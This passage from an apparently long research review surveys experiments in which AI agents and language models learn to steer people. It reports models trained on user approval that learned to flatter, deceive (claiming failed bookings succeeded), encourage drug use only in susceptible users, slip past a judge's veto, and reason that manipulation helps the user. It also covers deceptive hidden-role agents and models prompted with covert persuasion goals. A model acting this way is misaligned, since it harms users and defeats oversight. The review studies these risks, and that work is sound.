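The difference of 5 cents probably overstates what extortion adds, because the researchers sorted the players by how the games had gone. Someone who tried to extort and met a stubborn partner might have ended up in the second row. The difference between 1 in 17 and 13 in 29 is harder to dismiss, because the main change was the power to replace a partner. But more than half of the central players with this power did not use it to exploit anyone.

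The threat of replacement worked because central players acted on it. A partner who cooperated less than the other active partner had a 60.9% chance of being exchanged, compared with 20.6% otherwise. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative partner was active for only 30 of the 60 rounds and earned €4.59 in total, compared with €7.53 for the least cooperative partner in the other groups. In the 2014 experiment, a student could be sure of punishing the extortioner by refusing to cooperate, but here she could do so for at most ten rounds before someone who had been earning nothing took her place. Few partners tried to resist an extortioner, and those who did soon lost their places. In questionnaires afterwards, many replaced players said they regretted how they had played early on.

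## What small games prevent and what they leave untested

The people in these experiments had little to lose, and their dealings with the other player ended with the game. That kept them safe, but it doesn't show whether the agents, or the methods that produced them, would be safe outside these games. Researchers who build such agents disagree about this, and some don't discuss it.

### What researchers say about harm

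NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has researchers complete a checklist that covers the possible harms of their work. One question is about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) answered that this question did not apply to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, because "simple game-theoretic environments" pose no such risk.

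Their agents, called Reciprocators, played the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, always with other programs. Besides the points of the game, a Reciprocator receives an extra reward at each step $t$:

$$r^{\text{extra}}_t = B_{t-1}\,V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the amount by which the agent's action raises or lowers its partner's expected score, and $B_{t-1}$ is a running balance of favours. The balance goes up when the partner helps the agent and down when the agent helps in return. The agent gains by helping its partner when the balance is positive, but when it is negative, the agent gains by hurting its partner until the two are even.

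In the coin game, this taught simple learning programs to collect more of their own coins and fewer of the agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperated only intermittently. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the partner became predictable, the extra reward faded and the agent began to exploit the partner. The partner then defected more often, which increased the extra reward again and led the agent to resume cooperating.

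The checklist answer is right about the trained agents, which can only choose moves in two games, but the reward rule could also be used outside those games. Hurting a partner in the coin game means taking a coin, but an assistant with the same rule and access to someone's calendar would be rewarded for spoiling that person's day whenever they had failed to cooperate with it. Zhou and colleagues warn that other agents built to shape how their opponents learn readily exploit opponents with simpler learning rules or less computing power.

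Hong and colleagues call influence over people "a double-edged sword". They note that recommender systems pursuing the wrong objective have wasted people's time and added to polarisation. They want future agents to be properly uncertain, and they suggest using dialogue systems to test whether their results hold outside Overcooked. Liang and colleagues mention only benefits, such as robots that help elderly or disabled people at home. Jha and colleagues expect uses in household robots, cars and language assistants, though they left open the possibility of a machine that harms strangers.

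These statements conflict less than they seem to. An agent trained to play a kitchen game is harmless outside the game because it can't do anything there. The safety of the training method depends on which features of the game kept people safe, and on whether those features are still present when someone applies the method to a large model.

### Seven limits

A limit in a small game protects people if it removes the agent's means of pressuring them or its reward for doing so, but it merely hides harm if the agent would behave the same way without it. The table applies this test to seven features of small games and shows whether each disappears when the agent is a language model that can operate other software.

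| Limit | Does it protect people? | Does a tool-using language model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions | Yes, because the agent has no way to carry out most threats | Yes, unless the developer restricts its tools |
| Low stakes | It caps the loss but doesn't change the agent's policy | Yes, if the task involves money, health or work |
| Short episodes | Against slow tactics, if training episodes were short too | Yes, if it has memory and training rewards long-term results |
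| No language | Against spoken lies and threats, but not against misleading moves | Yes |
| No knowledge of the person | Partly, though agents can infer some things from play | Yes, if it can read her files or past conversations |
| Freedom to leave | Yes, but it hides how the agent would treat someone who can't leave | No, this depends on the person's circumstances |
| Skills that don't transfer | Yes, by accident | Largely |

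The software around an agent, not the agent's size, determines which actions it can take. *DPMT* (2025) put a language model into Overcooked and gave it a list of 21 preset actions, such as cooking a particular soup. Limited to that list, the model has hardly any more ways to pressure people than a small network with six actions. A developer can keep this protection with any model, but the assistant will be less useful.

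Low stakes, by contrast, don't restrain the agent, because its reward counts points regardless of what they are worth to anyone. The selfish adversary in the trust game learned to build up trust and then keep the money, and it would have followed the same policy if each unit had been worth a hundred dollars instead of a cent. The stakes do affect how much people lose, and people might have invested more carefully if they had more to lose.

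Overcooked games with people last a minute or a few hundred steps, which is long enough for quick tactics such as blocking the onions but too short for tactics that take weeks, such as making someone dependent on the agent's help. If only the test was short and the agent trained on long episodes, the test could miss a tactic that the agent had already learned.

An agent without language can't lie in words, but it can still mislead. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, trained agents for games in which each player has a hidden role and the others try to guess it from the player's moves. In slightly simplified notation, an observer's belief $b(z)$ that the agent has role $z$ changes after each move $a_t$ by Bayes' rule:

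$$b_{t+1}(z) \;\propto\; \pi(a_t \mid z)\; b_t(z)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid z)$ is the probability that a player in role $z$ would make that move. Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that friends make a certain move 80% of the time and enemies 20%. After seeing the move, the observer is 80% confident that the agent is a friend. An enemy can therefore earn trust by making the moves of a friend.

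The method estimates how much future reward the agent can expect from each set of beliefs, and shifts its policy towards moves that produce the valuable ones. The reward includes no term for deception, so the game's scoring determines whether the agent hides or reveals its role. In one game where the other players were programs, these agents won 55.7% of the time, compared with 34.3% for agents trained in the ordinary way. Sane and colleagues say the same mechanism could in principle train agents to deceive human users. They add that it needs a fixed game with a known list of roles, and does not extend to open-ended deception in natural language.

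Game-playing agents usually start knowing nothing about the person, but they can learn something within minutes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes an agent called CECP that practises with many partners in many Overcooked kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. The researchers could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal numbers, and this estimate improved as a game went on. When the partners were people, it loosely matched how much experience with the game they reported.

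The agent's choices also varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, with a well-trained artificial partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot. With a weaker partner, it took the onion to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be cooked. This is considerate, but an estimate of who is a novice could also show who is easy to lead. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) made the general point that, in human-robot teams, an agent that models what its teammate is thinking leaves that person open to manipulation, even if nobody intends it. The agent may pursue the right values and still make ethically questionable choices because it has more information or computing power than the person.

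Participants in a study can protect themselves by closing the browser window. But most Overcooked agents train with artificial partners that finish every episode no matter how the agent treats them, so the agent never loses reward by driving a partner away. This training could therefore produce a pushier agent than training with partners who sometimes quit. Building the agent on a language model doesn't change this by itself, but an employee whose company has chosen one assistant can't stop using it as easily as a participant can leave a study.

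### Plates on the counters

Researchers have the most data on the last limit, that skills don't transfer. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the demonstration agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. They stood in a corner or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, although they could still have made soup.

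Gessler and colleagues suspected that most such failures come from unfamiliar situations rather than from a clash of conventions. To test this, they trained ten self-play agents separately, let them play with one another and saved every tenth situation from those games. Each agent then kept training with copies of itself, starting from the saved situations. They repeated this ten times. The agents never trained with one another, so they had no chance to agree on a convention.

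This raised the average score with separately trained partners from 59 to 140 in the Counter Circuit kitchen and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, where agents earned 200 with their own copies. The agents had seemed unable to cooperate largely because they could not handle a kitchen in an unusual state. That weakness would also explain why agents trained in one kitchen scored zero in new ones.

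The researchers then built a harder version of the game, in which cooks see only the squares near them. In some of its kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. That cook can press a button that shows the other the recipe, for a penalty in points, or signal it without a penalty, such as by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Self-play agents settled on private signals of the second kind. In the simplest of these kitchens, they averaged 154 points with their copies and −55 with separately trained partners, because wrong dishes lose points. Practice from unusual situations raised the average with separately trained partners only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play did best with such partners, averaging 46.

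An agent this brittle would have trouble carrying out a plan to steer someone who leaves plates lying about. But this protection is accidental, and it weakens as agents get better at coordinating. CECP played with 73 people in two kitchens where it had never trained, and it scored higher than five other methods, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

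The standard game also can't test whether an agent would manipulate its partner by misleading them about facts they can't check, because both cooks see the whole kitchen. The new version gives one cook private information, but the cooks still share a score, so that cook has little reason to mislead the other about the recipe. The hidden-role games of Sane and colleagues combine private information with conflicting interests, but no people played them.

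### From kitchens to large models

The argument that large models could learn to steer people as game-playing agents do assumes that the training method can be applied outside the game, that a large model has the abilities the small agent lacked, and that the large model's reward still depends on what people do.

Reinforcement learning needs only situations, actions and a score, and researchers have already used it to train a small language model to exploit an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. But games also allow far more practice than conversations with people would. The CECP agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes roughly 28 hours at about 30,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. No company could hold 3 billion experimental conversations with people in any reasonable time. Some methods also need to restart the same opponent from scratch repeatedly, which Zhou and colleagues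 consider unrealistic when the two sides' interests conflict.

A developer can use simulated people instead, but the model then learns what works on the simulation. In the two-square task, an adversary trained on the wrong kind of learner lost much of its effect. This objection probably rules out copying the Overcooked recipe directly, but not every version of it. Hong and colleagues' agent learned from a small set of recorded games, and a company with a popular chat service has far more recordings. A language model also needs less practice, since it has already learned a great deal about how people talk.

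The second premise is easy to support. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) listed language, reasoning and human interaction among the capabilities of foundation models, and warned that every model adapted from one inherits its defects. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, models trained on human writing may pick up the manipulative strategies in it and use them without instruction. An Overcooked agent has to discover by chance the tactic of standing in front of the onions, whereas a language model's training data already includes descriptions of guilt trips and ultimatums.

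A large model's training text also describes these as wrong, and developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. Overcooked agents have no comparable training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of language-model agents on a reward for their collective result and then tested whether they would do harm. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack. At every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report.

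This is good evidence against assuming that a large model will do whatever its reward favours. However, the tests mostly involved flagrant acts, and in two of three scenarios about oversight, the agents became less likely to report to humans as training went on. A model that refuses to carry out a cyberattack might still nudge a user towards a better rating, which is less flagrant. Using a small model is also no substitute for using a small game. The researchers deliberately used a model below the frontier but caution that "Model size alone does not establish the safety of a system", because larger groups of agents performed better with a model of the same size.

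The third premise is always true in Overcooked, where the partner's cooking counts towards the score. For large models, it is true only of some training. If a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, changing a user's mind does not increase its reward. Even when people score the model, the scorer may be a paid rater rather than the user, and training then favours whatever impresses the rater. This seems to me the most important of the three objections, because it means the risk depends on how developers choose to reward the model.

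Some evidence supports the worry when the score depends on a user's reaction. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning led language models to encourage substance abuse in a mock therapy setting and to give politically flattering answers. The users were simulated, so the result is about what training rewards, not how real people would respond.

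### Players who risk only cents

Games may also exaggerate how easily people can be influenced. In Hong and colleagues' kitchen game, a player who switches from onions to tomatoes gives up nothing she cares about, and her score goes up. Someone choosing between two squares for a cent has little reason to think hard. A person deciding on a medical treatment or a mortgage can take a week and ask a friend, so a trick that relies on inattention would probably work less often.

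Low stakes likely have the opposite effect on threats, weakening them because the person has little to lose. In Overcooked, a player can lose only a few soups. This fits the experiments on extortion, in which people held out when refusing cost them a few euros but often paid when it risked all their remaining money. Small games therefore probably overstate manipulation that depends on inattention and understate coercion.

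Researchers could easily test the first half of this in Overcooked by paying some players a private bonus for every onion soup and seeing whether an agent that blocks the onions still gets them to switch to tomatoes.

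## Training language models on how users react

Researchers can train a language model much as they train an agent to play Overcooked, with another language model taking the place of the person. They mostly do this to make assistants more helpful over long conversations. Some also reward the model for how the user reacts, so it can raise its score by changing the user as well as by helping them.

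### Practice conversations

Developers usually train chat models on ratings of single replies. A question such as "Who is this article for?" may get a low rating because it gives the user no immediate help, so the model learns to guess instead of asking. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded each reply for how the rest of the conversation went.

To find out how it would go, they used a *user simulator*, a model that plays the part of a human user while another model trains. Theirs was GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to write like the user and to pursue a goal that the assistant couldn't see. Training worked like this:

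1. Take a conversation up to the user's latest message, and have the assistant write several possible replies.
2. Continue the conversation from each reply for a turn or two, with the simulator answering as the user.
3. Score each of the resulting conversations.
4. Adjust the assistant so that the replies that led to better conversations become more likely.

The score of a conversation $t$ is

$$R(t) = S(t) - \min[\lambda\, n(t),\, 1] + E(t)$$

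where $S(t)$ measures how well the final document, program or answer meets the user's goal. The second term is a penalty for length, with $n(t)$ the amount of text and $\lambda$ its price. $E(t)$ is a rating between 0 and 1 from another language model, which judges how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote a program that also deleted common words and changed everything to lower case, which the user hadn't asked for, and it failed the tests. The trained model first asked what the user wanted, and its program passed.

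In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". So training over whole conversations can make an assistant less likely to just agree with the user, at least when success at the task counts towards the score. The training also made the assistant ask more needless questions. On clear questions from another dataset, it answered directly 72% of the time, down from 90%.

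### Characters with private goals

In CollabLLM the assistant and the simulated user want the same result. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained models for conversations in which the two sides may want different things, such as negotiations. Each model plays a character with a private goal, and GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and scores how far the character achieved it. One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks helped, so GPT-4o also gives each remark a share of the credit:

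$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

Here $G$ is the score for the goal and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is the credit for remark $t$. If the character scored 9 out of 10 and a remark's credit is 0.5, its reward is 4.5. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rewards from the conversation so far, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model through conversations with copies of itself.

The final reward averages scores for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and learning new information. The researchers point out that a misleading claim in a negotiation can help secure a better outcome. Their scoring scheme has a separate measure for following social rules, but the final reward leaves it out.

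Being pleasant was an effective way for a character to get what it wanted. On a set of hard scenarios, a model rewarded only for maintaining the relationship scored 7.24 on achieving its goal, about the same as the 7.21 of a model rewarded for the goal itself. The model with all three rewards scored 7.81. Human raters gave that model 5.89, the model rewarded for the goal alone 5.80, and an older method 5.41. The researchers take the human ratings as evidence that the model had not just learned to score well with its judge. That seems right for the gain over the older method, but most of the benefit of combining the rewards disappeared when people did the scoring.

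### Where the comparison with games breaks down

The parts of this training correspond closely to those of the kitchen game.

| | Overcooked | CollabLLM | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | A copy, an imitation of people or a pool of agents | GPT-4o-mini playing a user | A copy playing the other character |
| Episode | One game | A conversation, simulated a few turns ahead | One conversation |
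| Action | One of six moves | One reply | One remark |
| Reward | Soups served | Task success, brevity and engagement | Own goal, relationship and information gained |

The biggest difference is that a language model starts with broad knowledge of people, so reinforcement learning only has to make some of the model's existing behaviours more common.

The practice partner also differs from the scripted cook, which may be unrealistic but cannot be flattered. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with a model's mistakes, and that a model can learn to win the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. According to *MIMESIS* (2026), ordinary language models also misrepresent how hard users are to work with. The paper describes a simulator trained to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it did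 better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that had practised with GPT-5.5. As in the kitchen, the choice of practice partner affected how well agents worked with strangers, though here the strangers were also language models.

In CollabLLM, a large part of the score comes from the task, and the user can't inflate that part. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), by contrast, the simulator can also rate each reply as the user, and the assistant is trained to maximise its average rating over the conversation. This resembles the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The assistants trained this way did well on a checklist of what good answers should contain, but a model could do so while also learning to influence its raters.

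### A thumbs up as the only reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained only on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users talked with it and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

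They used four kinds of conversation, each lasting one or two turns:

- *Therapy.* Users say that they badly want to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and they give good ratings to a chatbot that supports them. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to go about it.
- *Politics.* Users reveal their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.
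- *Booking.* The model tries to book a trip with a software tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. Users dislike hearing about errors. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- *Advice.* Users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. Those who try it have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

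The advice conversations are closest to the onion example, because the model gains by changing what the person does next. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic. The booking conversations don't depend on unusual assumptions about users, since anyone who can't see the error might give a thumbs up for good news.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. This is surprising because the method relies only on random variation in the model's replies to find new tactics, and the original model almost never behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough for training to move the model gradually towards unacceptable ones.

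The model learned to flatter, deceive and mislead, but the researchers don't report that it threatened anyone. Threats would probably have worked poorly, because users could respond with a thumbs down and the model had nothing to threaten them with. A reward based on approval therefore favours manipulation that people enjoy or don't notice, while a reward for getting a concession might favour open pressure.

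### Two users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Some rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and preferred sound advice.

Even if most users want sound advice, their reactions may not stop a model from learning to give harmful replies to the rest. Suppose a reply that suits the user earns 1 point and any other reply loses 1 point, and 2% of users want encouragement while the others want sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$ points on average. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it wants earns 1. The gain is small, but the majority never see the harmful replies,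 so they can't object to them. The highest-scoring policy is the same whether 2% or 50% of users are susceptible.

The trained model did learn to do this. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and treated everyone else appropriately. It did so even when these users weren't described as gullible, and the effect showed little sign of fading when the researchers made the group even smaller. But the model needed some cue to recognise them. In these experiments the cue was in the text it received, whereas a real assistant might find one in its memory of past conversations.

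An agent in Overcooked similarly estimates how skilled its partner is and adjusts its play. Developers want cooperative agents to adapt to the individual, but the same ability also lets a model trained on users' reactions mistreat only the people who will reward it.

Ordinary tests can easily miss such behaviour. The researchers ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Models trained only with susceptible users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. A tester would need to examine conversations like those in training to find the problem, and outsiders usually can't obtain them.

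### Safety examples and judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully, so that a user's thumbs up couldn't reinforce the behaviour. In three versions, the researchers gave the judge a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The judge often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

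Even when a judge can veto conversations, training can reward harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't detect. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then more often talked users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge could detect most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had passed.

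The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even if it had to misread their situation. Sometimes it wrote that it should manipulate the user for their own good. Someone monitoring the reasoning would catch these explicit mentions of manipulation more easily than the justifications. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

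The experiments show what can happen if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users do so. They also provide little evidence about gradual influence. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm was no greater than with one or two steps. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

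### Later tests and commercial products

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* comes close to a replication, since its models also learned to encourage drug abuse in a mock therapy setting. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a related idea with two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. Simulated readers chose between pairs of these texts, and the researchers trained the models on the texts the readers chose. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

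The results are more mixed than that count suggests. With one training method, the share of Qwen's news posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Many of the increases were also small in absolute terms. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. When real people compared its pitches from before and after training, they chose the new ones 56.2% of the time. Deception can't explain most of that preference, since so few more pitches were deceptive after training. The model had mainly learned to write more appealing pitches, though it also made slightly more false claims.

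Companies also train models on how real users react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Its predictions closely matched actual reactions over ten model updates ($r = 0.95$). The paper advises against using the reward model alone, because it mostly captures a positive tone. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users.

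*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was to increase engagement. Paid annotators supplied the main reward, and the team also selected training examples by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, where the reward model strongly preferred the new replies but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team had optimised for the reward model past the point where its scores predicted users' behaviour. The main measures of the replies cover features such as length, emoji, refusals and a preachy tone, but not manipulation.

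Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, give a more detailed account of the trade-offs. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental health support. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or return within some number of days. They then chose among possible replies by a weighted sum of these predictions:

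$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i\, \hat v_i(s)$$

where $\hat v_i(s)$ is the predicted probability of behaviour $i$ after conversation $s$, and $w_i$ is positive for behaviours the company wants and negative for those it doesn't. Changing the weights changes what the chatbot aims for, which let the team try out different aims on simulated users first.

Rewarding only users' agreement achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the best balanced set of weights did. But users also wrote shorter messages, so the apparent fall in their distress may only mean that they revealed less. Rewarding long messages led users to ruminate, and signs of distress became more common. Selecting replies only by the predicted chance that a user would come back days later worked poorly, because a single reply barely changes that chance.

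That last result suggests a practical limit on long-term steering. It is hard for the model to learn that a remark on Monday led to a visit on Friday, just as it is hard for an Overcooked agent to learn that five idle steps led to later soups. But a developer can get around this by rewarding early signs of the later outcome, and in this case rewarding agreement was almost enough by itself.

Zhu and colleagues instead balanced 26 signals, and rejected another set of weights that was predicted to raise retention more but made users say less. In a live test, their model brought more users back and increased signs of therapeutic progress. They argue that people have to return to benefit from the chatbot. Their results suggest that developers can train on users' reactions without simply maximising them, but the outcome depended on a company choosing to accept lower predicted retention.

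### How well current models cooperate

Training of this kind might be less worrying if language models were bad at predicting people, and several studies from 2026 suggest that they often are. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models with partners they had not practised with. In one game, Bob must guess whether Alice sees a cat or a dog. A correct guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

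The lamp is useless unless both players know what it means. If Bob has to guess, they average 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet many models chose the lamp. Gemini 3 Pro switched it on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, each reasoning that its own interpretation was the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, removing the wall about 5% of the time instead of 75%.

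GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games. Newer models didn't consistently do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A short set of shared written principles solved the problem in this game, so the models could follow a sensible rule when they had one.

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied encounters in which a pedestrian and a driver both want to cross a junction first. They recorded 3,456 encounters between people, then had five lightweight language models take over one side at thousands of points in the recordings. Three models made collisions more likely without getting through first more often. A fourth got through first more often but also raised the risk of collision, and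 GPT-5.4-Mini was safe but gave way too much. Asking the models to consider the other side's intentions didn't solve the problem.

The researchers then drew three principles from successful human encounters: make the outcome clear early, let one side claim priority while the other yields, and respect who has the advantage. These helped all five models. A small policy trained from them played live with people and earned nearly four times the total score of a baseline strategy, and 43% more than pairs of people did.

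In this game, the pedestrian loses 150 points in a crash and the driver only 100, and people playing the driver went first more often, even from equal positions. An agent that follows the third principle and respects such advantages will coordinate smoothly, partly because the side with more to lose gives way. But the same imbalance helps an agent that makes threats, and the total score doesn't show whether the order of crossing is fair or rests on the pedestrian's fear.

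Models are also poor at predicting how people will use the models' work. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects and music producers, as they worked with AI agents on their own projects. The professionals used 66% of the agents' contributions unchanged, edited 19% and rejected 15%. When models were asked to predict these decisions, GPT-6 had an F1 score of 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1%. F1 combines the share of actual cases a model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%. The models also overestimated how satisfied people were, and seeing more of the earlier work didn't reliably improve their predictions.

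Cooperation can also break down because a model is unwilling to cooperate, even if it understands its partner. In *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), small open models played repeated games in which each player gains by free-riding on the others. Showing the models the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models fresh from their initial training, and by about 11 points in versions fully trained as assistants. So training a model to be a good assistant doesn't necessarily make it more cooperative. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and played only with copies of themselves, whereas GPT-5.2 cooperated readily in its games with people.

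### How much skill steering takes

A model that coordinates poorly with people can still steer them, because much steering takes less skill. In the lamp game, a model has one chance to work out what a particular partner will think. A model in training gets thousands of chances with many users, and it only has to repeat what worked on average. The model that lied about bookings could learn to do so by receiving a thumbs up for good news, without a theory of its user's mind.

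The KOLAB results are therefore less reassuring than they seem. A model that cannot predict how a person will react may still produce the replies that earlier users rewarded, because it was trained on their reactions. Some tactics also work on many people without tailoring. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on behaviour, and a model can use these on someone it knows nothing about.

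More elaborate steering does require an accurate picture of the person, as it did in the two-square task. A weeks-long plan would go wrong if the model kept misjudging the person's mood. Weak coordination probably also limits unspoken threats. An agent that stops passing onions as a threat has to predict whether its partner will understand why, and models that misjudge how a partner will read a lamp could easily misjudge this too. An agent that can talk can avoid this problem by stating its terms.

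## Experiments on how conversations with large models change people's choices

The chatbots that learned to lie about bookings were trained on simulated users, who may be easier or harder to influence than real ones. Other researchers have had finished models talk with real people, tens of thousands in the largest studies, and checked what those people thought or did afterwards. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model what to argue for, so the results don't show whether training would give it such a goal.

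What the researchers measured also matters. A model that changes people's stated opinions may not change what they do, since signing a petition or giving up some pay requires at least a small sacrifice, unlike moving a slider on a survey.

### A model with a covert goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a proposal, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In finance, they divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they picked a problem, such as poor sleep, and said which of two supplements they preferred, one of which was more effective but riskier.

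About a third of the participants then read six cards about the topic. The rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges. In one version, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund, and told it not to invent information or deceive. In the other, they told it to pursue its goal with specific manipulative tactics. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how people would have chosen without any influence.

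Afterwards people gave their view again and made two decisions. One was a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or see an adviser, and the other involved their pay. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra dollar on their investment plan, which might double or halve it. In health, they could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but people learned this only at the end, so they chose believing that the money was real.

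The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome. "Changed sides" counts only people who started out on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Read cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
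| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In policy and finance, the model changed far more people's minds than the cards did, but its effect on what people did with their money was smaller. The increase in donations was not statistically significant, and in health there was hardly any difference. In finance, people staked the bonus on the plan they had chosen, so that result may partly reflect how confident the conversation had made them.

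The experiments measured both belief and action, but their results do not separate persuasion from manipulation. Someone who changed sides might have been convinced by a good argument or given in to a guilt trip, and the outcome would look the same. The model did not coerce anyone, because it could not penalise people for disagreeing.

### Manipulative cues and success

To measure the model's use of manipulation, the researchers had another language model search its replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, blaming an outside group, false urgency, and casting doubt on other sources of information or on the person's own judgement. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them. When they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive, the figure was still 8.8%.

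These percentages are approximate. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. Ordinary people and experts also disagreed about the difficult cases.

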